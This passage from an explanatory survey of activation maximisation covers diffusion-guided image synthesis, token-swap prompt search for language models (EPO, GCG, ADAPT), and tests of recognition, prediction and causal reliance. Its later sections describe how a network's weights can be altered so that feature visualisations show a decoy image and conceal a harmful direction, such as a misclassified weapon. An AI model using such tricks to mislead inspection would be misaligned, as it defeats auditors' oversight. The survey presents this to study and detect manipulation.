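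Zhou and colleagues found a real latent that behaved much like this in DINOv3, a vision model that learns without class labels. At lower activations, the images contained green surfaces and line markings, and at higher activations they consistently showed a tennis ball.

### Why a maximum is untypical

Ordinary activation maximisation with a regulariser is a special case of the same framework. Maximising s(x) − λR(x) gives the same image as maximising exp(s(x) − λR(x)), so it finds the most probable image of a distribution in which exp(−λR(x)) plays the role of p(x). In many dimensions, the most probable image can be a very poor representative of the distribution.

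Take an image with 3,072 values, each an independent draw from a bell curve around mid-grey with a standard deviation of 1. The most probable image is plain grey, because mid-grey is the most probable value for each number. Yet a draw from this distribution practically never looks plain. Its squared distance from grey is the sum of 3,072 squares that average 1, so the distance is about √3072 ≈ 55. Zhou and colleagues prove that the chance of landing within half the typical distance is at most

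exp(−9d/64)

for d dimensions. Here that is exp(−432), or less than 1 in 10¹⁸⁷. Any particular image close to plain grey is more probable than any particular noisy one, but there are so many more noisy images that they make up practically the whole distribution.

Small random errors in the optimiser do not help, since they only produce images close to the maximum. The example proves that a maximum can be untypical, which is a good reason for caution. It does not prove that every optimised image is untypical, because photographs are not independent noise.

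### Steering a diffusion model

We cannot compute p(x) for photographs, so Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model as an approximation. Their method, EnergyDPS, works as follows:

1. Start from random noise.
2. Let the diffusion model predict the finished image from the current noisy one.
3. Compute the latent's activation on this prediction, and its gradient with respect to the noisy image.
4. Take the usual denoising step, which includes some fresh noise, and add a multiple of β times the gradient.
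5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no noise remains.

This is classifier guidance with an activation in place of a class's log probability. Each run starts from different noise, so different runs can show different facets.

The samples follow p(x)·exp(βs(x)) only approximately. Exact sampling would require calculating how the reweighting changes the distribution at every noise level, but EnergyDPS uses the gradient on the predicted image instead. In their experiments, Zhou and colleagues also departed from the formula by switching the guidance off whenever the activation exceeded a preset cap.

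DiffExplainer, an earlier method, steers a text-to-image diffusion model by replacing words in its prompt with a few vectors, which it adjusts until the generated images activate the unit. This restricts the search to images that some prompt can produce, which suits a class such as "candle" better than a texture without a name. DEXTER, a related method that searches for actual words, reached an activation of 1.4 on one wing-like latent, while the other methods reached about 15.

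### The test on DINOv3

Zhou and colleagues compared EnergyDPS with MACO and DiffExplainer on 100 randomly chosen latents of a transcoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder, in an intermediate layer of DINOv3. They tuned each method so that its images activated a latent about as strongly as the four ImageNet photographs that activate it most, so no method could gain an advantage by producing a weaker or more extreme response.

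Four people and two AI models then looked at sets of four images without knowing which method had made them. They described what the images had in common and rated how clear it was, from 1 to 4.

| Method | Average activation | Human score | GPT-5.4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.5 | 1.92 | 2.09 | 2.57 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.3 | 1.95 | 2.14 | 1.90 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.2 | 2.92 | 2.90 | 3.09 |

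The published human scores match the averages of only the first three raters. The averages across all four are about 2.02 for MACO, 1.79 for DiffExplainer and 2.88 for EnergyDPS. Every rater scored EnergyDPS highest, but the margins varied widely. One rater gave it 2.90 and MACO 2.77, while another gave it 3.57 and MACO 1.02. The raters' descriptions also agreed slightly more for EnergyDPS than for the other methods.

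The MACO baseline is in some doubt because the paper expands the name as "masked augmentation-consistency optimization" and describes a method that optimises pixels directly, which is not how MACO works. The comparison also leaves out *VITAL*.

The raters judged whether four images share a clear concept, not whether the latent detects that concept. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet tends to draw recognisable things, so some of the clarity may come from this prior. One result suggests that not all of it does. When Zhou and colleagues used EnergyDPS on 100 single neurons and 100 latents, GPT-5.4 gave the neurons an average score of 2.24 and the latents 2.90. The prior was the same for both, so the difference must come from the units.

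The choice of prior still affects image quality, which fell from 0.58 to 0.48 on an automatic measure when the diffusion model was trained only on faces. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a prior based on natural images may favour natural-looking explanations and miss unnatural patterns that the model being explained responds to. Similarity to photographs is also only a proxy for what people can understand. EnergyDPS is slower than MACO, taking 96 seconds per image compared with 48 on the same hardware.

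The prior keeps guided samples recognisable, but strong guidance still moves them far from ordinary images. Zhou and colleagues measured this for one latent by comparing sets of samples with unguided ones. The distance was 0.3 between two unguided sets, 30 for guided samples with an average activation of 6, and 65 for those with an average of 16.

### When a second objective takes over

It is tempting to improve the images further by adding another objective, such as a class score or a match to a text description. If f(x) is the second score and η its weight, the distribution becomes

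q(x) ∝ p(x)·exp(βs(x) + ηf(x))

The new term can change the subject of the images while the activation stays the same. Suppose 1% of the images with a certain activation show sharks, and f is 10 for sharks and 0 for everything else. With η = 1, each shark image becomes exp(10) ≈ 22,000 times as likely relative to the others, so sharks make up 99.6% of the images at that activation. Someone who saw only the samples would conclude that the latent detects sharks.

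Zhou and colleagues produced this drift deliberately by adding CLIP's score for a description of a great white shark. Across four samples, the latent's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7 while the CLIP score rose from 4 to 41, and the content of the images changed completely. When they rewarded pixel-by-pixel similarity to a reference picture, the samples increasingly reproduced the picture while the latent's activation stayed roughly constant.

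Some distortion is provably unavoidable whenever the second objective requires a higher average f than the latent's distribution has. A high activation on the finished image is therefore not enough to show that the image depicts the latent. Repeating the run with η = 0 shows which parts of the image depend on the added term.

A second objective is justified when we are studying both scores, for example to find which features a network associates with a particular class. This also applies to a joint objective for two neurons, where f is the second neuron's activation. The samples then illustrate the pair, so we should not use them as pictures of either neuron alone.

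## Using the same objectives on language models

Activation maximisation also works on language models, which take in text instead of pictures. The objectives need almost no change, but the optimisation loop has to be changed because a program cannot alter a word by a small amount.

### Logits and directions in a language model

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens and outputs a logit for every token that could come next. These logits serve as the class logits. Maximising the logit for "dog" means searching for text after which "dog" is a likely next token.

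In a language model, every token has an activation vector h, and each layer adds its output to this vector. The running sum is called the residual stream. A direction v in the residual stream gives the objective h·v, as in an image layer, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can supply the directions. The objective can use h from the last token or from whichever token gives the highest value.

### Searching by swapping tokens

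A language model first replaces each token with its embedding, a fixed list of numbers. Gradient ascent can adjust these numbers, but the result usually lies somewhere between the embeddings of real tokens, and rounding it to the nearest one can lose much of the activation. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, therefore worked only with real tokens and used the gradient to suggest swaps. If g is the gradient with respect to the embedding at one position, the estimated effect of replacing token a with token b is

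g·(E_b − E_a)

where E_a and E_b are the two embeddings. Suppose g = (2, −1) and the current token's embedding is (1, 1). Switching to a token at (3, 0) has an estimated effect of 4 + 1 = 5, and switching to one at (1, 3) has an estimated effect of −2. One backward pass gives this estimate for every token in the vocabulary at every position. But a swap is a jump, not a small step, so the estimate can be badly wrong and the program still has to run the model on each candidate.

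The objective for a prompt t combines the activation f(t) with a fluency term:

L_λ(t) = f(t) − λ·H(t)

H is the cross-entropy, the average of −log p over the tokens, where p is the probability of a token given the tokens before it. Predictable text has a low H. H averaged 3.7, with a standard deviation of 1.1, in 12-token extracts from the training text of Pythia-12B, the language model used in these experiments.

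Nobody knows the right λ in advance, so the search, evolutionary prompt optimisation (EPO), uses eight values between 0.1 and 10 at once:

1. Start with eight random prompts of 12 tokens, one for each λ.
2. Run the model on each prompt and compute the gradient of L_λ.
3. At every position, shortlist the 512 tokens with the best estimates.
4. Make 32 copies of each prompt, and in each copy replace one randomly chosen token with one from the shortlist.
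5. Run the model on all 256 copies. For each λ, keep the copy with the highest L_λ.
6. Repeat from step 2, for 300 rounds in total. Every 30 rounds, discard all prompts except the best one for a randomly chosen λ, which helps the search to escape from local maxima.

An earlier method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), is the same loop with one prompt and no fluency term.

The objective for the token "dog" was its logit minus the highest other logit, so a positive value means "dog" is the most likely next token. The search rejected prompts containing "dog", because otherwise it often repeated the word. The table shows how the choice between three of the resulting prompts depends on λ.

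| Prompt | Logit difference | H | L at λ = 0.1 | L at λ = 1 | L at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a | −1.58 | 4.28 | −2.0 | −5.9 | **−44.4** |
| canine not running is shown by 1. >The | 3.24 | 5.34 | 2.7 | **−2.1** | −50.1 |
| canine reading Bh triv … The | 4.62 | 9.84 | **3.6** | −5.2 | −93.8 |

The strongest penalty selects the most natural text, but "dog" is not the most likely next token after it. The weakest selects something close to gibberish.

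### Neurons and random directions

Thompson and colleagues also maximised single neurons. They ran the search 60 times on a neuron in layer 10 that responds to "for example", "i.e." and the Spanish "ejemplo". Some of the resulting prompts contained misspellings such as "Exsample", and others ran several of the phrases together, as in "ie example, if". These combinations suggest that the neuron adds up evidence from different phrases, which would be hard to discover from ordinary text. Single runs were unreliable, because the highest activation they reached varied from 2.4 to 10.2. The neuron also responded to many unrelated prompts, at activations up to 5. For a neuron in layer 3, even the prompts that activated it most had no clear theme.

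Their third objective was a set of random directions in the residual stream, 50 at each of seven layers. With no limit on fluency, EPO reached higher values than the best match in 100 million tokens of training text. When they counted only prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, the training text reached slightly higher values. As with images, the search finds an input for a direction even if the direction has no meaning.

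### ADAPT

SAE latents can be difficult targets because a latent may respond to a single rare token, and the search has little to guide it until the prompt contains something close to that token. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) combines two kinds of search to deal with this, using the latent's activation at the last token as the objective.

ADAPT begins with a beam search, which extends many short texts in parallel with tokens that the model predicts and keeps the texts with the highest activations. It also inserts tokens in the middle of the texts, because adding them only at the end would keep changing the last token. For a latent that responds only to "foo", a search that only added tokens at the end would produce "foo foo foo" and never improve the words before "foo".

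The best texts then go through 25 rounds of swaps. Each round draws replacements from either the gradient estimates or the model's predictions, with equal probability. The prompts are divided into three groups, and the search always keeps the two best in each, so that early success in one group cannot eliminate the others. A fluency penalty increases during the search.

Cardoso and his co-authors tested this on 486 latents from six layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. They chose latents that differed in how often they are active, how many tokens activate them and how concentrated the activation is on single tokens. ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of the latents, EPO on 78.6% and BEAST, a pure beam search, on 84.0%. GCG had done better than BEAST in the early layers and slightly worse in the last ones, which may explain why combining the two approaches helped.

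They also compared each prompt with the 15 dataset examples that activate the latent most, and counted the prompt as a success if it ranked near the top five. They found many latents on which only ADAPT succeeded and very few on which only GCG did.

Three people then rated prompts for 60 latents from 1 to 5 by how clearly each prompt showed the latent's pattern. ADAPT's prompts got the highest ratings. Among GCG's prompts, ratings correlated with activation (0.645), and the prompts that activated the latent more strongly than the best dataset example were nearly all interpretable. Adding a fluency penalty to GCG did not improve the ratings, and stronger penalties lowered the activations. However, the raters could see an explanation of the latent and its top dataset examples, so they only had to recognise a known pattern in a garbled prompt, which is easier than discovering it from the prompt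 alone.

GCG beat EPO on 63% of latents in this comparison, but Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, found that EPO beat GCG on 92% of the latents they compared, from a set of 205. They counted only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, which excluded most of GCG's output. Cardoso and colleagues compared activations regardless of fluency and gave EPO 50 rounds instead of 300. Within these cross-entropy limits, EPO's prompts also beat the top dataset examples on 95% of latents. Graham and colleagues improved EPO slightly by periodically freezing the tokens with the highest activations and letting another language model refill most of the others.

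ADAPT can also maximise two latents together. To stop one from taking over, its authors used

(a^0.1 + b^0.1)^10

Activations of 8 and 8 score 8 × 2¹⁰ = 8,192, while 16 and 0 score 16, although both pairs sum to 16. For a latent about Marvel films and another about magnets, the search found a prompt containing "Stark magnet" (Tony Stark is a Marvel character). The search did not work for every pair, since two latents that each need a particular token may be impossible to activate at the same position.

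### Training a model to write the text

These searches start from scratch for every direction. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) instead trained a copy of the language model Qwen3.6-27B to write a text for any direction added to its activations at a placeholder token. The original model then reads the text, and the reward is the highest cosine similarity between the direction and the activation vectors of the last 16 tokens. The trained copy has much the same role as the generator networks used for images.

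For 64 activation vectors recorded from ordinary text, the best of eight generated texts reached an average cosine of 0.81 after subtracting the average activation vector, compared with 0.40 for EPO and 0.39 for GCG. Writing 64 texts took about 3 seconds of GPU time per direction, compared with 932 seconds for EPO, though this excludes training. Texts for random directions averaged only 0.05, so a low cosine is some evidence that no text matches the direction well.

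The method was less reliable for SAE latents. Across the 512 latents tested, at least one of eight texts activated the latent 89% of the time, but this fell to 62% for the rarest quarter.

### When a prompt explains a direction

The fluency term is a prior over texts. For a prompt of n tokens, n·H(t) equals −log p(t), where p(t) is the probability that the language model gives the whole prompt. Multiplying the objective by n/λ gives

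(n/λ)·L_λ(t) = log p(t) + (n/λ)·f(t)

The best prompt is therefore the most probable text under p(t)·exp(βf(t)), with β = n/λ. The same reweighting produces varied images from a diffusion model, but EPO looks for the maximum instead of drawing samples. The maximum can be atypical here too, because prompts with very low cross-entropy often repeat the same word, so *ContextBench* sets a lower limit on cross-entropy as well as an upper one.

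A prior can also fill a prompt with sensible words unrelated to the direction. To find which words affect the activation, Thompson and colleagues tried 32 replacements for each token and recorded how the activation changed. A layer-2 neuron depended on the last few tokens, while a layer-17 neuron depended on earlier ones. If replacing a word leaves the activation unchanged, the word is probably there for fluency and should not be part of the interpretation.

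An optimised prompt is most informative when it corrects an existing explanation of a latent. Graham and colleagues used optimised prompts to show that a latent with a misleading description in a public catalogue responds mostly to the number "1". For another latent, the top dataset examples mentioned recent celebrities, but prompts with famous people from the past activated it more strongly. We can test both findings on new text.

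Other prompts raise the objective without helping to explain what we wanted to understand. In one test, the task was to rewrite a sentence in a story about a healthcare plan so that experts would find the plan "rash" rather than "sound". EPO produced text about shingles, fever and headache, which made "rash" likely in the sense of a skin condition. The logit for "rash" covers both meanings, so the search raised it through the unintended one.

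In *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, Saini, Tang and Liu (2026) found prompts that changed a model's behaviour but revealed little about the direction they were optimised for. They used EPO to find prompts that push activations away from a direction for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. They computed the direction either as the difference between class means or as a weighted sum of 20 SAE latents. With the class-mean version, the share of sycophantic answers from Llama 3.1 8B fell from 72% to 50%, the level expected if the user's opinion has no influence. Prompts for a random direction left it at 74%, so the choice of direction mattered. One of the sycophancy prompts was "Confederate Telegraph, its editor and publisher,". Others included the letter "b", which probably worked because the sycophantic answer was often option A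 and language models tend to copy tokens from the prompt.

Fluent text on a consistent theme can still mislead. De Schamphelaere and colleagues made directions for 334 known text concepts and asked another language model to identify each concept from ten options. The model was right 96% of the time when shown eight generated texts, and 61% when shown the best passages from a 10-million-token corpus. One of the failures was the direction for structured lists. All 64 generated texts were lists, but their items were about politics, and the model based its answer on the content.

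A set of strong examples can also be too narrow. In another test, a language model wrote a description of each SAE latent from 16 examples, then used it to predict which new passages would activate the latent. With descriptions based on generated texts, the model identified 38% of the activating passages, compared with 71% for descriptions based on corpus passages. It also wrongly accepted fewer of the non-activating passages, 1% compared with 9%. Using the 16 most varied of 64 generated texts instead of the 16 strongest hardly helped, perhaps because all 64 showed the same facet of the latent. The test favours corpus examples because the new passages were also ordinary web text, but that is the kind of text on which we usually want to predict a latent's behaviour.

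## Testing what the image is taken to show

Optimised images, like the texts generated for language models, can have a clear theme and still be a poor guide to their target. People use these images to support three claims, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | Test | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| People can recognise what the image shows | Ask people who don't know the target to label the image | Their labels for real images |
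| The image predicts what activates the target | Ask which of two new natural inputs activates the target more | Answers without the image, and answers based on natural examples |
| The network relies on the target | Change the target's activation and measure the output | Changes of the same size along other directions |

None of these claims implies the others. Suppose an image optimised for a direction in a bird classifier is one that everyone recognises as a bird feeder, and photographs with feeders have the highest activations along that direction. The classifier may still not use the direction if all species visit feeders equally often.

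### Can experts recognise the images?

Gustav and colleagues tested recognition with images of human tissue. They kept the weights of UNI, a large vision transformer for microscope images, fixed and trained a linear layer on top to output class logits. One version distinguished nine types of tissue from the bowel, and others distinguished up to eleven cancers. For each class, they started from a random image and changed it over 8,192 steps to raise the class's logit.

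Four pathologists, one of them board-certified, labelled real tissue images and optimised ones independently. They could choose one class or mark an image as uncertain. Fleiss' κ measures how far their agreement exceeded chance:

κ = (P − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P is the share of pairs of raters who give an image the same label, and P_e is the share expected by chance. If nine labels are equally common, P_e is 1/9, so a κ of 0.75 means two pathologists agree on 78% of the images, and a κ of 0.31 means they agree on 39%.

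| Images | Labels | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Real tissue | Nine tissue types | 0.75 |
| Class visualisations | Nine tissue types | 0.31 |
| Atlas images | Nine tissue types | 0.58 |
| Atlas images | Five cancers, with colon and rectum merged | 0.82 |
| Atlas images | The same five cancers, all separate | 0.59 |
| Atlas images | Eleven cancers, with adenocarcinomas merged | 0.37 |
| Atlas images | Eleven cancers, all separate | 0.11 |

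The highest and lowest atlas results differ in both the number of cancers and the fineness of the labels, and both seem to matter. Labelling colon and rectal cancer separately lowers κ from 0.82 to 0.59. Going from five cancers to eleven lowers it from 0.82 to 0.37, even with related cancers merged.

The four pathologists could agree on a label and all be wrong, so Gustav and colleagues also compared their labels with the intended classes. The pathologists recognised the class visualisations for fat, lymphocytes, normal bowel lining and tumour fairly consistently, but often confused smooth muscle with stroma, the connective tissue around a tumour. For the eleven separate cancers, their accuracy was low and they hardly agreed with each other.

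Gustav and colleagues conclude that the ambiguity comes from the tissue rather than the visualisations. Agreement on the atlases fell when the labels were finer, as it did on real images. Stroma and smooth muscle also look alike under the microscope, because both contain elongated cells and take up the same pink stain.

This can only be part of the explanation, because the tissue types were the same for the real images and the class visualisations and so cannot explain the fall from 0.75 to 0.31. It is also hard to reconcile with the classifier's accuracy on real images, which was 86% with eleven cancers and 82% with five, whereas the pathologists agreed far less on the atlas for eleven. Surprisingly, the pathologists also labelled some class visualisations of a lymphoma, which typically has sheets of large lymphoid cells, as sarcoma, which has bundles of elongated cells.

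The atlas images came from layer 14 of 24, so they may lack distinctions that the network makes only later. Each one also depicts an average of many activation vectors, possibly from several classes. To test whether these factors or the tissue itself caused the disagreement, the pathologists could label real images from the same atlas cells. If they agreed on those but not on the optimised image, the tissue could not be the cause.

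Automatic measures did not replace the experts. When the classes were easy to tell apart, labels based on class attributions matched the pathologists' labels about as well as the pathologists matched one another. Measures of visual similarity gave mixed results, and a standard statistical distance did hardly better than chance. (Ratings of how clear a set of images looks, as in the DINOv3 comparison, also test recognition rather than prediction.)

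### Can people predict activations?

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether optimised images help people predict how InceptionV1 responds to new photographs. Participants saw reference images for one channel and then chose which of two photographs activated it strongly. The references were either optimised images, made with the method from *Feature Visualization*, or photographs that produced extreme activations.

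Participants were right 82% of the time with optimised images and 92% with photographs, compared with about 50% without reference images. They were also faster and more confident with photographs. With a single reference image, accuracy fell to 65% for optimised images and 73% for photographs. Experts did no better than laypeople.

The task somewhat favours photographs, because the references and the test images came from the same collection. Optimised images might be better at showing which part of a photograph matters. Dog eyes nearly always appear with dog faces, for example, so photographs alone may not reveal which of the two a channel detects.

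Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this with 323 online participants. Participants saw two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a channel, each with a square covering a different part. One square reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation.

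Participants were right 60% of the time without references, presumably because guessing that the main object matters is often correct. Optimised images raised this to about 67%, as did photographs, a mixture of the two, and photographs with everything blurred except the most important patch.

Both studies tested single channels, as did *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), which found that neither larger models nor larger datasets made individual units easier to interpret. It explicitly assumes that each feature corresponds to one unit, an assumption that superposition calls into question.

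Newer studies do test combinations. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) compared single neurons with directions learned by methods such as sparse autoencoders and matrix factorisation. An earlier version, *Local vs distributed representations* (2024), describes three experiments with a pool of 560 participants. People found the learned directions easier to interpret, especially in the deepest layers, and the directions also contributed more to the model's decisions. This is good evidence for studying combinations, but the work did not compare optimised images with photographs.

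In *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) showed people a feature visualisation and maps of the important image regions, then asked them where an SAE latent would be active in a new image. Latents from supervised vision transformers were consistently easier to predict than those from self-supervised and foundation models. A related paper, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), adds a separate test of whether people can describe what a feature represents.

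Transformers mix information from the whole image, so the place where a latent is active may not contain what activates it. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) describes a latent for despair that was most active on a patch of floor. The activation depended on spilled pills and a frowning face elsewhere in the picture.

Han and colleagues used attribution methods to trace activations back to the input, then checked the result by pasting patches into a blank image in order of importance. Patches chosen by attribution restored the activation faster than patches chosen by how active they were. The researchers also inspected 100 latents in each layer by hand. A mismatch between where a latent was active and which part of the image caused the activation was most common at layer 22, where it affected about 14% of latents.

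### Prediction tests with AI models

AI models can replace human participants, which makes it practical to test many directions. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Terra which of two unseen photographs activated an SAE latent more. Each benchmark had 1,000 latents, with five pairs of photographs per latent. The photographs in a pair were similar overall but differed greatly in how strongly they activated the latent.

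They compared several kinds of evidence, including edited images. To make one, they took a photograph's activation vectors, raised or lowered the latent along its decoder direction, and used another network to turn the result back into an image. The table gives the accuracy for bird photographs and the vision model DINOv3.

| Evidence about the latent | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Text description | 62.8% |
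| Photographs with high activations | 66.3% |
| High-activation photographs and edited images | 68.2% |
| Photographs with high and low activations | 73.0% |
| High and low activations, and edited images | 74.8% |

Adding edited images to photographs with high and low activations improved accuracy in seven of eight combinations of dataset and model. In one example, a latent seemed from the photographs to respond to pale tail feathers, but it could also have been responding to the tail's pose or to the bird being in flight. Raising the latent turned the tail whiter, which confirmed the first explanation. Still, adding photographs with low activations helped much more than adding edited images, and is far easier.

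The edited images did not always change the latent's activation in the intended direction. For latents that describe one patch, they did so only 64.4% of the time. For latents that summarise the whole image, Gu and colleagues combined the decoder directions of many patch latents, and the figure was 87.0%.

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) adapted a prediction score from language models. A language model writes an explanation from captions of image patches and a latent's activations. A language model then predicts the activations for patches from other images using this explanation. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, and they validated it in a user study.

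This score did not correlate with several common shortcuts, including the SAE's reconstruction error, its sparsity and the similarity of the images that activate a latent. The shortcuts did not correlate with one another either. A latent whose top images look alike therefore still needs to be tested on new images.

### Does the network process optimised images normally?

A good prediction test uses natural inputs because the network may respond differently to optimised images. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) first showed that this is possible by building such a difference into a network. They wanted a unit A that responds to feathers in photographs but whose optimised image shows doughnuts.

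Let F be the activation of the original feather unit and D that of a doughnut unit. An added classifier outputs E = 1 for photographs and E = 0 for optimised images, including the noise at the start. With a large constant k, the circuit works like this:

B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

Suppose k = 1,000 and a feather photograph has F = 12 and D = 1. Since E = 1, B is zero and both C and A are 12. During optimisation, E = 0, so C is zero and A equals D. The gradient then comes only from the doughnut unit.

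Geirhos and colleagues added such circuits to the last layer of InceptionV1, which let them swap the images of all the classes or replace them with the Mona Lisa. Accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They also altered a layer of ResNet-50, by adding units rather than a classifier. These units stayed at zero for photographs and became active only at the much higher activations that optimised images reach. Visualising each of the layer's 512 units then produced nearly the same image, and accuracy did not change.

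Geirhos and colleagues then looked for a similar separation in an unaltered InceptionV1. They optimised images for the class logits and measured how closely the activations in each earlier layer correlated with those for photographs of the same class. They rescaled the result as

(r_opt − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff)

Here r_opt is the correlation between optimised images and photographs of the class, r_same is that between photographs of the same class, and r_diff is that between photographs of different classes. If these were 0.32, 0.50 and 0.30, the score would be 0.1. A score of 1 means the optimised image resembles the class as closely as another photograph of it would, and 0 means it is no closer than a photograph from a different class.

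The scores were close to 0 over the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Some difference in early layers is unsurprising, because optimised images have unusual colours and textures. But the middle layers detect parts of objects, and an optimised image of a cat should activate some of the same units there as a photograph of a cat.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these images do not explain how the network processes natural inputs. Their evidence rules out treating an optimised image as an ordinary member of its class, but their conclusion goes further than what they measured. A correlation over a whole layer includes many activations that hardly affect the class logit, so neither a low nor a high value proves whether the logit depends on the same units. They also tested only one network and one visualisation method.

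### Why a maximum says so little about other inputs

Suppose we know the highest and lowest values of a function f and the inputs that produce them. If we guess that the value of f at any other input is the midpoint of those two values, the error will be at most half the range. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos and colleagues also prove that for neural networks in general, no method of interpreting the two extreme inputs can guarantee a smaller error.

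Even a weighted sum of two inputs, each between 0 and 1, illustrates the problem:

f = 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂

g = 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂

The functions f(x, y) = 0.9x + 0.1y and g(x, y) = 0.1x + 0.9y, with inputs between 0 and 1, have the same maximum at (1, 1) and the same minimum at (0, 0), but at (1, 0) f is 0.9 and g is 0.1. The extreme inputs therefore show that both weights are positive but not which is larger. Similarly, an image that strongly activates every neuron in a combination doesn't show which neurons have the larger weights.

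This result is only about guarantees. Optimised images can still help with the networks people train in practice, as the 82% accuracy in the experiment by Borowski and colleagues shows. Geirhos and colleagues themselves recommend the images for exploring a network but not for confirming a hypothesis.

### Hiding a direction from feature visualisation

An added circuit is easy to find by inspecting the network's design. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, got a similar effect by changing only the weights. They fine-tuned a network so that, near the usual starting noise and along the route from there to a chosen picture t, the gradient of the target's activation is

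γ(t − q)

where q is the current image in the coordinates used for optimisation and γ is a constant. Each step of size ε multiplies the distance to t by 1 − εγ. With εγ = 0.1, only 1% of the distance remains after 44 steps. A second term in the fine-tuning loss keeps the activations for ordinary photographs close to their original values.

In a ResNet-50, this made the image for "wolf spider" resemble a Dalmatian and reduced accuracy from 76.1% to 75.1%. Altering wider networks reduced their accuracy less. Among networks trained on CIFAR-10, the narrowest lost 30 to 51 percentage points and the widest lost 2 to 5.

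The method also works on a combination of neurons. Bareeva and colleagues computed a class-mean direction in the vision model CLIP for a kind of weapon that a classifier had wrongly learned to treat as harmless. After fine-tuning, the optimised image for this direction showed a penguin. The direction still separated photographs of the weapon from other photographs perfectly, so someone relying on the optimised image would have missed the fault.

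Natural images exposed the manipulation. About 91 of the 100 photographs that most activated the weapon direction were the same before and after the manipulation, and none showed a penguin. For the wolf spider, about 72 were the same. This check can fail too. *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* (Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues, 2023) showed that an adversary can manipulate which dataset images activate a neuron most, as well as the optimised images. Deliberate manipulation is mainly a concern when the network comes from someone with a reason to hide something.

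### Does the output depend on the direction?

To test reliance, we have to change the activation and see whether the output changes. If d is a direction of length one, we can remove it from an activation vector h with

h′ = h − (h·d)d

For an SAE latent with activation f_i and decoder direction d_i, Gu and colleagues used a more flexible form:

h′ = h + (γ − 1)·f_i·d_i

A γ of 0 removes the latent, 1 leaves it unchanged and 2 doubles it. The formula changes only that latent's contribution to the original vector, so it doesn't introduce the SAE's reconstruction errors.

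Suppose h = (5, 4) and a latent has an activation of 5 along (0.6, 0.8). Removing its contribution, (3, 4), leaves (2, 0). A class logit with output weights (1, 0) falls from 5 to 2, while one with weights (0.8, −0.6) stays at 1.6. Only the first class depends on the latent, although the latent's image is the same in both cases.

Methods that replace h with the SAE's full reconstruction need an extra control, in which the replacement is made without changing any latents. When *Steering Sparse Autoencoder Latents to Control Dynamic Head Pruning in Vision Transformers* (2026) ran this control, accuracy fell by only 0.12%, so the reconstruction could not explain the much larger effects of changing latents.

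Changing the picture is a less direct test than suppressing a latent inside the network. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does both with an aircraft classifier. It blurs the patches where a latent is active and compares the effect with that of blurring random patches of the same image. Separately, it suppresses the latent inside the network. If a latent responds to engines, blurring an engine also removes its shape, colour and surroundings, so the classifier's output may change even if it doesn't depend on the latent.

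*Beyond Interpretability* (2025) found that setting the most active latents in a CLIP model to zero, or reversing their sign, sharply reduced classification accuracy. This is evidence that the group matters, but not that each latent does. Flovik edited single latents in a ResNet, which changed the accuracy for particular classes, and also validated the main steps of this approach on a vision transformer.

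Other latents have no effect on the output, even when their meaning is clear. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) studied a model that estimates the direction a neutrino came from. Its SAE had latents that matched physical quantities, and these matches held up in validation. For most of these latents, removing them or raising their values did not change the predicted direction. One latent linked to brightness affected the prediction, but raising its value did not have the same effect as more brightness. So a latent can contain information that the output does not depend on, or affect the output in a way its label does not suggest.

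### Controls and interactions

An intervention needs a comparison because almost any large change to an activation vector affects the output. For a logit with weights w, a step of length one along d changes the logit by |w|cos θ, where θ is the angle between w and d. In a layer of 512 neurons, the cosine between w and a random direction is typically about 0.044 in absolute value, so a direction with a cosine of 0.5 should have about 11 times the effect of a random one.

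Tests should compare the sizes of the effects instead of counting how many exceed a threshold. In *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026), 328 SAE latents exceeded a fixed threshold for causal influence, and 225 still did when random directions replaced the trained decoder directions. Much of the result evidently depended on when the latents were active rather than on their directions, so other latents with similar activations are a useful second control.

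For a joint objective, we also have to remove the neurons both separately and together. Suppose A and B are both active, and each contributes 1 to the output when the network simply adds them. The table shows how much the output falls in three cases.

| How the output uses A and B | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds them | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Needs both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Needs only one | 0 | 0 | 1 |

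In the last case, removing one neuron at a time would suggest that the network uses neither. The same problem can affect a single direction if another direction carries the same information, so finding no effect is weaker evidence than finding a clear one. Setting an activation to zero can also create a vector that no natural input produces. Replacing the activation with its average value, or with its value for another photograph, helps to avoid this.

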